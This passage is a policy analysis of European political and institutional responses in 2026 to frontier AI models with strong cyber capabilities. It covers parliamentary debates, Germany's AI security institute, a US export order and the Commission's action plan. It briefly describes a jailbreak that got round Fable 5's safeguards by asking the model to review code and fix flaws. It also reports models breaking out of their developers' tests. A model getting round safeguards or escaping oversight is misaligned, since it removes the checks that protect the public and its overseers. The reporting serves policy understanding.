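By early May some members of the European Parliament had written a letter raising the alarm, according to Politico. On 6 May Parliament's single market and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the cyber risks of models like Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. It sent a representative to a later meeting, covered in IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, but members were unhappy that it had not sent the executive they had asked for.

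Several MEPs at the May hearing thought EU law inadequate, for different reasons. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* quotes Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal, asking for "clear rules" because such systems could lead to large attacks on hospitals and banks. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, wanted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, to apply sooner. Leïla Chaibi of The Left doubted that existing law could deal with open-source models that might match Mythos within six to twelve months.

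Officials replied that the EU should first use the laws it had. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, pointed to the enforcement powers the office would have from August. Her colleague Despina Spanou wanted governments to finish putting the NIS2 directive into national law. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that 21 of the 27 member states had done so. Hans de Vries of ENISA expected a few painful years but no "doomsday", and noted that companies were already using less advanced models to repair flaws.

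The following week OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, offered the Commission access to a new model with strong cyber abilities. The offer came from George Osborne, a former British finance minister working for the company. OpenAI had also begun contacting national governments. The Commission welcomed the offer. By then, Schaefer reports, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining Mythos.

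OpenAI's offer may have made oversight seem less urgent, because it showed that governments could obtain a powerful model by agreement. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal, feared that Washington might decide which models Europeans could see, and wanted access to Mythos "on equal terms". Her colleague Sandro Gozi concluded that Europe should not depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its weaknesses.

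#### The debate of 19 May

The liberal group Renew Europe secured a debate in the full Parliament on 19 May. The Council of the EU's *Debates taken by the Presidency on behalf of the Council* (2026) gives its official title as "EU cybersecurity and preparedness in view of advanced AI systems". Members therefore discussed frontier AI as a preparedness issue, which advocates of the security argument had wanted. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* describes what speakers from each group asked for.

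| Group and speakers | Access to Mythos | Defences | European technology | Oversight of providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP, centre-right (Wawrykiewicz, Salla) | – | A strategy against AI-powered cyber threats | Priority for European companies | – |
| S&D, social democrats (Mendes, Benifei) | – | More resources and protected infrastructure | Cloud computing and "equivalent firepower" | – |
| Patriots, far right (Pokorná Jermanová) | – | Security testing and practical exercises | – | – |
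| ECR, conservatives (Szydło, Ciriani) | – | Secure systems | European models and computing power | – |
| Renew, liberals (Agirregoitia Martínez, Groothuis) | – | ENISA turned into an AI cyber task force | Less dependence on foreign suppliers | Certification, but only of AI security tools |
| Greens/EFA (Gregorová, Lagodinsky) | As quickly as possible | A single cybersecurity market | An AI "defence shield" built in Europe | Regulatory power as a means of gaining access |
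| The Left (Kountoura, Chaibi) | – | A dedicated AI cyber strategy | Investment in Mistral AI | Supervision of models with offensive abilities |
| ESN, far right (Uhrík) | – | – | Investment in European companies | – |

Elena Kountoura made the clearest call for oversight, saying that models with offensive cyber abilities "must not be freely accessible without supervision". Anthropic was already restricting Mythos, so her principle would matter more for the next developer to build a model with similar abilities. Her group, The Left, is one of the smaller ones in Parliament and could not change the law alone.

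Brando Benifei's request is more surprising because he had led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act for the social democrats. His reported remarks were about matching the power of Mythos and did not mention the Act's duties for providers. Markéta Gregorová, for the Greens, wanted the EU to use its regulatory power to obtain the model "at any cost".

Renew, which had called the debate, demanded stronger cyber resilience, an AI cybersecurity strategy, faster implementation of NIS2 and a large language model that complies with EU law (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*). None of its demands concerned supervising Anthropic. Bart Groothuis, who had negotiated NIS2 for Parliament, expected Chinese open-source models to catch up within months and wanted the Commission to give companies practical advice before then.

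Competitiveness remained an argument against regulation after Mythos, and two ECR Group politicians saw the security threat as compatible with fewer rules for companies. In the group's *Europe must strengthen cybersecurity without repeating the mistakes of overregulation*, Beata Szydło, a former Polish prime minister, blamed excessive regulation for paralysing European industry, though she accepted that citizens needed some rules to protect them from cyberattacks. Her colleague Diego Solier was blunter, saying "Regulation is not what we need," according to The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up*.

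Henna Virkkunen, answering for the Commission, said that the AI Act, NIS2 and the planned revision of the Cybersecurity Act already provided the necessary legal tools. She promised a list of actions within weeks and did not rule out doing more. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, speaking for the Council, noted that from August the Commission could require companies to reduce the risks of their advanced models. National ministers rarely mentioned the systemic-risk rules in response to Mythos, but Raouna was describing existing law on behalf of all the governments and took no position on changing it.

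Parliament can end such a debate by voting on a resolution, which would at least have set out what a majority wanted, but it apparently did not do so here. *Renew Plenary Priorities* (Beaudouin, 2026) gives only a debate time for this item, while it lists votes on steel imports, victims' rights and the rule of law in Slovakia.

### Advocates find few takers for oversight

On 15 April eight AI safety groups responded with a public letter asking the Commission to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. They pointed out that only 36 of its roughly 140 staff worked in the safety unit. Regnier said the office had built "state-of-the-art model evaluation capacity", but confirmed that Anthropic had not given it full early access.

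Interest in the staffing argument extended beyond the groups that usually favour AI rules. Pisonero Hernández reports that Piotr Müller, who belongs to the same conservative group as Szydło and Solier, asked Virkkunen about the office's technical capacity after the news of Mythos. His question is only weak evidence that he supported the rules.

The most detailed proposal came from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Świeboda (2026), in *Preparedness can't wait*, argued on 28 April that frontier models should undergo independent assessment against clear criteria before commercial release. The assessment would cover how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. This goes further than the AI Act, which makes providers responsible for testing their own models, although the code of practice normally also requires outside testers.

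Świeboda also wanted companies to release powerful models in stages, with public bodies such as the AI Office among the early users. He saw Project Glasswing as a possible template but worried that it gave some companies a commercial advantage. He rejected licensing, under which a public authority would decide who could use a model, because it might keep the best defensive tools from the civilian operators of power grids or hospitals. His proposals gave security ministries a reason to support both access to the models and oversight of them.

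In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, the French AI safety group CeSIA doubted that the Commission would stand up to Washington over AI, because its enforcement against online platforms had been slow and weak. CeSIA hoped that Mythos might change the Trump administration's mind about regulation, and saw an opportunity for an international agreement at the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May.

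There is no public record of a European government adopting Świeboda's call for independent assessment in these weeks. Cuerpo's mention of the AI Act and Kountoura's demand for supervision came closest to support, but neither set out a comparable proposal. This was partly because Anthropic had tested its model, found it dangerous and held it back, which is roughly what the systemic-risk rules are meant to achieve. Europeans were left complaining that they had been excluded, and the obvious remedy was access to the model.

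Advocates of regulation could answer that nothing had obliged Anthropic to be so careful, and that another company might release a similar model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that Chinese and open-source developers might match Mythos in six to twelve months. This was a good argument for having rules in place before then, but also for spending on defences, because downloadable models are hard to oversee.

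Access soon became easier. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, after the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the company also offered access to ENISA, which was testing a later version by September.

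Mythos also became part of an older dispute about how much power EU bodies should have over national ones. A text from the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, cites the model among growing cyber threats but warns that strengthening ENISA could weaken national agencies.

National cyber officials took up frontier AI in Brussels on 1 June, in a Council group that deals with security. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) for its working party on cyber issues lists a discussion of how advanced AI affects cybersecurity, with presentations by the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service and its intelligence centre, ENISA and the team that protects the EU institutions' own networks. The agenda item does not mention the duties of the companies that make the models.

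## National security bodies and the US export controls, from June 2026

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council responded to the risks of frontier AI models by deciding to set up a national AI security institute, which would test advanced models but have no power over the companies that make them. Four days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two strongest models. After that order, Germany's interior minister spoke mainly about the danger of relying on other countries for frontier models.

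### Germany's AI security institute

Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, where ministers sit with representatives of the security agencies (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). At the same meeting, the council discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying civilians and the armed forces in a crisis. Those who argue that frontier AI is a security issue had wanted it on this kind of agenda.

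Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted the institute to test new models such as Claude Mythos quickly and to advise the government, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). The institute was to work on security (protection against cyberattacks) and safety (keeping models from becoming dangerous to humanity).

The government divided the first phase of the work along the same lines. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" institution that relies on two existing authorities. BSI, the cyber agency that had contacted Anthropic in April, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. This core was operating by early August, and the government formally launched the institute in Berlin on 31 August. The interior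 and digital ministries share responsibility for it.

The council's decision seems to have concerned mainly cybersecurity, but the government plans a broader institute in a second phase. The institute would also assess the opportunities of AI and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. At the launch, the digital ministry warned of increasingly concrete risks from loss of control, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to its remit.

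Such an institute could test for biological threats from models that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules may not cover. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. These specialised models may fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

#### Money and staff

The government has not published a budget. Most proposals are modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and, according to the German digital industry association Bitkom, more than 250 staff. Bitkom's position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) calls for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that, with the money released only as the institute succeeds in hiring leading experts.

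Hiring them will be difficult under German public-sector rules, which generally bar federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues suggest a state-owned company modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for high-risk innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and lets it manage 30% of its annual federal funding flexibly across financial years. A testing institute would need similar freedom, because its priorities could change within weeks of a new model's release.

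Progress since the launch has been slow. Days afterwards, Wählisch (2026) noted in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had not settled the institute's relationship with other agencies or what would happen if its researchers found a serious risk. On 27 October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The institute was operating, but it consisted mostly of existing German agencies.

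### Who lobbied the ministries

Germany's public lobbying register records which ministries interest groups contacted, the kind of evidence that is missing for the EU-level campaigns of 2025. KIRA, a German centre that studies AI risks, sent its proposal to the chancellery, the foreign office and the ministries for digital and economic affairs in March 2025. Its register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes an independent scientific body that would detect AI-related threats to national security early and would not regulate. The entry does not list the interior and defence ministries as recipients.

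On 7 May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies, wrote to the interior, defence, finance and digital ministries, among others. In *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), it asked for a national institute to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and for German and European AI systems to detect and stop them. So companies took the security argument to security ministries, but they used it to ask for testing, cyber defence and European technology.

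After the decision, OpenAI also declared its support. Its *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a register entry dated 5 August, states that the company supports a German institute and is contributing its experience from abroad. Bitkom's members include almost all the large global technology companies. The institute thus has the support of companies whose models it would test. These companies can benefit from expert testing without the threat of a fine, so their support for the institute does not mean they support binding duties.

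Bitkom wanted the institute to cover offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, a list close to the one in the code of practice. It wanted to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. In 2025, members of the European Parliament feared that a focus on catastrophic dangers would push other harms aside. That is a smaller problem for a specialised research institute than for the AI Office, which has to enforce all the systemic-risk rules.

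### Why the institute cannot regulate

The main reason is access to unreleased models. Bitkom argues that companies voluntarily show their models to the British institute because they benefit from its expertise. A company would be more cautious if the testers could use what they found against it. Pralle and colleagues add that developers need to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator before deciding what to share.

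EU law also left Germany few alternatives. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a national institute could not have taken over enforcement of the systemic-risk rules. The German government said its institute would complement the Act's authorities and not duplicate their work.

The institute's temporary set-up does not fit this design well. BSI has enforcement powers over information security, and the Federal Network Agency is Germany's central authority for enforcing the AI Act. A company might worry that the agency would use confidential test results to ask the Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two authorities, without details about individual developers. But this is hard to do while the institute consists of those authorities, because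 their own staff help produce the information.

### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, to the public. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the company received a US export control directive covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

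The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably separate users by nationality. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The US government cited national security but gave no specific reason in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

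Anthropic distinguished this jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work before the launch, though the company expected someone eventually would. The German Marshall Fund took the jailbreak more seriously, as a technique that could help with cyberattacks, but it also reported that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the US government had not published its evidence, so European officials had little basis for deciding who was right.

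On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5, but only for approved US government bodies and participants in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards against jailbreaks, after being unavailable for less than three weeks. Its users had learned that the US government could remove a commercial model overnight.

#### A recall without the AI Act's safeguards

The US government had forced a model's withdrawal. The European Commission can do the same under the AI Act, but the procedures are very different. The Commission may request a withdrawal only where this is necessary and appropriate, and a provider it fines can go to the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic received its order with no public process. The Commission's powers were also still seven weeks from taking effect.

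Supporters of the AI Act could have cited Anthropic's complaint in their favour. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they did so through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The AI Act's procedure is closer to such a process than the US order was, although the Act does not require approval before release. Anthropic also said the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. It mentioned no EU authority, even though it had offered the model to the public in Europe.

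### From attackers to dependence

The US order appears to have been a response to officials' worries about misuse of a jailbroken model. In Europe the discussion quickly turned to dependence on the United States. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told reporters on 16 June that the world was in an AI race and that countries had to help shape the technology. Otherwise, he said, "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims." He thought China might soon have comparable capabilities and said Europe should develop its own instead of relying on partners and friends, according to DPA's *Minister* (2026).

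Dobrindt's remarks matter because he is responsible for domestic security and oversees BSI. He accepted that frontier models could be dangerous, which is the first step in the security argument for oversight. But in his reported remarks he proposed a European model as the remedy and did not mention duties for Anthropic or other providers. In the same week, a Commission spokesman said that officials increasingly saw the technology as "a strategic asset" and that talks on access would continue.

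The argument about dependence also suited people who wanted fewer rules. In *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026), Bitkom's head, Bernhard Rohleder, calls for powerful European AI and says AI companies need "less regulation" and governments that buy their products. A security minister who wants a European alternative to Anthropic can therefore end up agreeing with the competitiveness argument. Any European company that caught up with the frontier would have to pay to comply with the systemic-risk rules.

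Security agencies were already acting on similar concerns in their own purchasing. According to the German Marshall Fund, France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier for large-scale data analysis. Its German counterpart also changed supplier. These contracts were for data analysis software, not frontier models, but they show that the services wanted to rely less on American technology.

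#### The case for relying on American models

Simon Grimm drew the opposite conclusion the day after the council's decision. In *Getting frontier access*, he argued that governments should use the best available models for defence and security, even if they are American. He thought European models might be good enough to write emails, but a small difference in ability could decide a cyberattack or a battle. He wanted national institutes to build long-term relationships with AI companies and then obtain secure access to their models for armies and security services.

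The US order came three days later and exposed the main risk in this plan. Grimm had partly anticipated this risk by proposing that American models run on computers inside Europe with no internet connection. He compared this to Britain's Trident nuclear missiles, which Britain controls but relies on the US to maintain. The US government could not switch off these models remotely, but it could block updates, and without updates they would soon fall behind because the field moves so quickly.

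Dependence also gives governments a reason to want independent testing. European officials with good access to Fable 5 could have checked the jailbreak themselves and perhaps challenged the US decision with evidence.

### France, other governments and the defence ministries

France created INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in January 2025, well before Mythos. INESIA is a network of existing organisations, including the cyber agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry. Its tasks include analysing risks to national security and supporting the application of AI rules, so it is more explicitly linked to regulation than its German counterpart.

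A government that creates an AI institute does not necessarily support strict rules. France created INESIA less than two weeks before the Paris summit at which President Macron promised simpler regulation. Germany pressed for more simplification of the AI Act in the spring of 2026 and approved its institute a month after the EU reached a deal. Both governments evidently considered testing frontier models compatible with lighter rules for companies.

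Bitkom's June 2026 list of nine countries with AI security institutes includes only one EU member, France. On that count, Germany became the second of the 27 member states to have one. Some other governments had focused on enforcing the AI Act. Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023. Italy's 2025 AI law made the national cybersecurity agency a market surveillance authority, so a security body there can formally ask the Commission for help with a model. Germany's BSI is not a market surveillance authority and would have to go through the Federal Network Agency.

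The position of Germany's defence ministry is harder to establish. The defence minister sits on the National Security Council, but the council announces only joint decisions, not what each minister argued for. The digital and interior ministries and the chancellery chose the institute's first location. Bitkom wanted the defence ministry to receive the institute's regular reports, which would give it a reason to follow the tests. None of this shows whether the ministry supports duties for model providers.

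Armed forces may also have had little direct experience of these models. Grimm wrote in June that there was no public record of a European military or security agency using frontier AI in its operations, whereas the American National Security Agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks. Secret use is possible, but a defence ministry that sees frontier AI mainly as a capability it lacks is likely to ask for access to the models before asking for rules on them.

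### What national institutes can and cannot do for the AI Office

Voluntary testing has worked well enough in Britain to be a serious alternative to regulation. The British institute published independent results on Mythos while the Commission was still negotiating for access. National security is also a good reason for member states to do some of the testing themselves. A German institute could compare a model's abilities with classified information about hackers targeting German power companies, which the government would be reluctant to send to Brussels. However, Bitkom notes that the institute would need a new legal basis before it could see classified material.

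| | Institute on the German model | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | If the provider agrees | Normally a report by release day, from providers that signed the code |
| Power to demand information | None | Backed by fines since August 2026 |
| Classified information | Possible with a new legal basis | Only what governments choose to share |
| Models not offered in the EU | Can test them if the provider agrees | Generally outside its powers |
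| After a serious finding | Advises the government, with further steps unsettled | Can seek restrictions or a recall |

Voluntary access is weak because a company or its government can refuse it. Pralle and colleagues point to recent reports that even the British institute may struggle to see models before release. The US order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for testers working for allied governments. A legal duty to provide access would not fully solve this problem, because the Commission cannot make an American company break American law. But the duty would give the company a reason to resist a US order or seek an exemption, since its European business would be at stake.

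Copying the German plan across the EU would also cost about €2 billion a year if all 27 governments paid for an institute on the scale Bitkom proposed, and much of that would go on testing the same few models. Smaller countries could not afford an institute like that and would depend on what others chose to tell them. Companies would probably work with only a few institutes, as Anthropic did. Each additional institute with access to an unreleased model would also be another place from which someone could steal it.

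National institutes could help the AI Office by sharing test methods and specialists, especially on biological risks, where the Office relies heavily on contractors. German officials were already in technical contact with the Office by August. But the institutes would also compete with the Office for a small number of experts. Grimm complains that the Office has rigid pay scales and waits months for new staff, so an institute with SPRIND's freedoms could easily outbid it. The Office would keep its legal authority, but companies and governments might get used to taking their most important questions elsewhere.

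Much depends on what information the institute may share. Suppose German testers discover, a month before a model's release, that it can break into hospital networks. They could warn BSI, which could help hospitals prepare, but they could not delay the release. The AI Office could seek restrictions once the model was on the market, but might not learn of the problem until the provider's report arrived. If the institute had promised the company confidentiality, it could tell the Office that some new models have this ability, but could not name the model.

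## The Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, and what followed from July 2026

On 7 July 2026, a week after Anthropic began restoring the models that the US government had made it switch off, the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The plan promised European capacity to test frontier models, guidance on who should have access to them and help repairing software, but it placed no new duties on the companies that build the models. The binding part of the Commission's response was the AI Act, which it could enforce from 2 August. The first incidents it pursued involved models that had broken out of their developers' tests, and no criminal or foreign state had misused them.

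### What the plan contains

The European Commission issued the plan as a communication, a policy document without legal force. Five of its measures concern frontier models or defence against attackers who use them.

| Measure | Who acts | Date | Money | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Commission, through a dedicated call | 2027 | No sum given | No, providers can use other evaluators |
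| Blueprint for structured access | Commission with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | No sum given | No, it is guidance |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Last quarter of 2026 | No sum given, and users pay their own costs | No |
| Open-source patching pilot | ENISA with the Commission, governments, industry and software developers | Last quarter of 2026 | No sum given, and sponsors contribute staff or tools | No |
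| Working group on frontier AI in defence and dual-use systems | Commission with ENISA, the European Defence Agency and governments | None | No sum given | No |

The closest figure to a budget is €200 million for research and development on AI and cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget period, but the Commission described this as investment already under way. It estimated that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier capabilities, and that public money could cover only part of this.

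#### An evaluation capacity for Europe

The Commission wanted a European organisation, or group of organisations, that could test models before release. Most of the leading external evaluators are based outside Europe, and the AI Office itself has contracts with American groups. The call must include cybersecurity, and the Commission hoped to build on the expertise that some member states were acquiring. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said the aim was for the capacity to be operational by 2027.

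It would fit into the code of practice, under which providers normally have to use outside testers and pass the results on to the AI Office. If OpenAI hired the European evaluators, for instance, the AI Office would see their findings. The evaluators could not certify a model or block its release. The European Commission also promised criteria for deciding which outside testers qualify under the code, but gave no date.

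Companies may be reluctant to use such a service. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred to have Britain's AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. European evaluators would not be regulators either, but the Commission said it intended their work to support the AI Office. A company that already works with the British institute would need a reason to use the European evaluators as well, and the plan offers little beyond help with compliance.

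#### The blueprint for structured access

The Commission complained that companies often decide who may use a restricted model without explaining their criteria. Its blueprint is meant to set out how a provider could choose European users, with separate criteria for national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers. It would include security conditions so that wider access does not make a model easier to steal or misuse. Providers would also be encouraged to tell the EU early about planned access programmes.

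The blueprint should also cover what EU bodies do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as the United States had done less than a month earlier. Separately, the Commission and national governments would explore buying access together. A joint contract might give European customers more bargaining power, but neither step could override a US export control, which US suppliers would still have to obey.

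Although the Commission ruled out new obligations, the blueprint could influence how companies meet existing ones. The code of practice already lists staged access as a possible safeguard, so a provider that followed the blueprint could cite it when explaining its precautions to the AI Office.

#### Evaluating a model and testing its usefulness

The European Commission distinguished evaluating models for the AI Act from testing them for cyber defence, two tasks that much of the debate over Mythos had conflated. Evaluation for the AI Act measures the risks a model creates and how well the provider's safeguards work. Testing for cyber defence checks whether a model suits a particular job, such as scanning a network for flaws or responding to an attack. The Commission considered that the two require different skills and resources.

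Suppose a model finds forty unknown flaws in a hospital's software in an afternoon. A defender would count that as a success, then check whether the model reported false alarms or disrupted the hospital's systems. An evaluator working on AI Act compliance would treat the same result as evidence of a dangerous capability, then try to find out whether a criminal could get round the safeguards and obtain the same help.

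The secure testing platform is for defenders, who would bring their own access keys and tools and try out models on simulated networks that copy the systems of power companies, hospitals or banks. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre would control who takes part, with help from Europol and others, and ENISA would combine the results. The Commission did not say whether the AI Office would receive them. An interior ministry could therefore support and benefit from the platform without taking any position on what Anthropic or OpenAI must do.

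#### Patching open-source software

For the patching pilot, ENISA would list the open-source components that critical infrastructure depends on and match their maintainers with sponsors. A government, a manufacturer or a power company might lend a project skilled staff or pay for AI tools. The Commission cited industry figures that 98% of codebases contain open-source software, and that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries have a high-risk or critical vulnerability.

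AI had made this work more urgent because models' ability to find flaws was improving faster than their ability to help people repair them. The Commission planned a separate competition, also due to start by the end of 2026, to develop an AI system that assists with repairs. The pilot addresses a weakness in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers who cannot keep up with thousands of new reports. But it depends on finding sponsors, and it would not fix flaws in the commercial or custom-built software that hospitals and banks also use.

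#### The defence working group

The working group would deal with the security risks of using frontier models in defence and in dual-use critical systems. It would give the European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop military capabilities together, a part in discussing these risks. The 2025 strategies contained nothing comparable. But the Commission announced the group in a passage about funding European AI for defence, and did not include it among the plan's nine key actions.

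The group's subject is also narrower than it appears. As a buyer, a defence ministry might ask whether a model could leak military plans or fail during an operation, or whether a foreign supplier could switch it off. The ministry could address these concerns by writing stricter contracts or choosing a European supplier, without supporting any duty on companies that sell models to the public.

### One sentence on preparedness and a footnote on biology

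The European Commission's main security strategies of 2025 did not mention the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. The Commission connected the two in its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, but only in one sentence. After listing the AI Act alongside the EU's main cybersecurity laws, it wrote that these measures together contribute to the objectives of the Preparedness Union Strategy and ProtectEU.

Advocates of oversight can quote that sentence to an interior ministry, but it would have been more useful with tasks attached. The Commission did not add frontier models to the EU-wide risk assessment planned for 2026, or ask for its crisis exercises to include AI-assisted attacks. The most practical link is a suggestion that national cyber authorities cooperate with the AI Board, where appropriate, when they assess how well critical infrastructure is prepared.

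The plan gives biology far less attention than cybersecurity. A footnote names it as another area where misuse of increasingly capable models could endanger public health and security, and the Commission hoped that the new evaluators would also give early warning of risks in biotech. But no key action deals with CBRN weapons, and the call for evaluators must cover cybersecurity but need not cover biology. That is understandable in a cybersecurity plan prompted by Mythos, but it leaves biology mostly to the AI Office and its contractors, even though patching cannot help there and the case for model oversight is strongest.

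### "Mostly recommendations"

Bertuzzi wrote that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. He said critics saw this as a familiar EU habit of responding to complicated problems with paperwork. In the parliamentary debate that day, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right EPP, argued that Europe's main dependency was on AI infrastructure, not models as such.

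The Commission does not seem to have answered this criticism directly. The closest it came was Virkkunen's presentation of the plan, where she said the EU was "not starting from scratch" and was turning its existing laws into action. She pointed to the AI Office's upcoming enforcement powers and urged governments to implement NIS2.

The critics were right about the plan itself, since every measure on access or testing depends on voluntary cooperation and none has a stated budget. But the Commission also had the AI Act, which already required providers to assess and reduce the risk of cyber misuse, with fines available from August. Repeating those duties in a new law would have added little. The more important question was how far the Commission could use the Act, especially before a model reached the market.

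Much of the plan's most ambitious language concerned European models. The Commission warned that without them Europe would remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others could suddenly switch off. It was already supporting a European open-source model and working with France and Germany on a joint frontier research effort. Avoiding dependence had thus become part of the Commission's security policy alongside model oversight, and was estimated to cost much more than oversight.

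### How the EU obtained access to Mythos

Reports of when the EU gained access to Mythos differ by more than three months, most likely because some journalists described Anthropic's offer to ENISA as access while ENISA and the Commission were still negotiating the conditions.

OpenAI acted first, offering the Commission ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for cybersecurity work, in May. Schaefer reported on 12 May that the company was sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments, along with security briefings by its engineers. LaCasse, drawing on a Politico report from the previous day, described talks about access. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had opened its programme but the Commission was still arranging to take part.

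Anthropic was still refusing at that point. The change came at the end of the month:

- On 29 May, Commission officials met the company in San Francisco, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.
- Over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg for *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).
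- On 2 June Anthropic announced the programme's expansion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had "received access".

That last report was premature, at least for ENISA. Anthropic required every new participant to meet its security requirements first, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that the two sides were still discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A cybersecurity agency had reason to worry about this, because using an American company's model to search its networks could reveal their weaknesses to that company.

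Ten days later the US order cut off foreign users altogether. The controls were gone by the time of the Commission's plan, and Bertuzzi then wrote that European authorities and ENISA had gained restricted access through Glasswing. He may have meant the June offer or limited use of the earlier preview version. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the first official confirmation that ENISA was testing the model, telling reporters that the agency had Mythos 5. AFP quotes him attributing this to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". He added that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

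Press reports put the EU's wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 at three or five months, and they can all be correct because they count from different events. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) counts three months from Anthropic's promise to the delivery. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) also counts three months, but from the model's release to selected partners. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French site BDM, counts five months from the April announcement.

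BDM also places ENISA's testing under Article 55 of the AI Act, which is probably a mistake, because that article sets duties for providers and ENISA does not supervise providers. According to Nieuws.nl, ENISA is testing how well the model detects vulnerabilities, which is closer to the work planned for the defenders' platform than to a check on Anthropic's compliance.

Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use its August powers to obtain Mythos "if needed". Access came less than six weeks after those powers began, so Anthropic may have preferred to cooperate before officials made a formal demand. But the company had already promised access in June, and the export controls account for part of the delay. Public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

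The model ENISA received was also one version behind Anthropic's latest. On 1 September, the company had launched Mythos 5.1, with better cybersecurity and biology capabilities, and limited access to verified organisations, which did not include ENISA. Defenders can still find many flaws with the older version, but the head start European officials had wanted since April was smaller than the news of access suggested.

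### Enforcement since August

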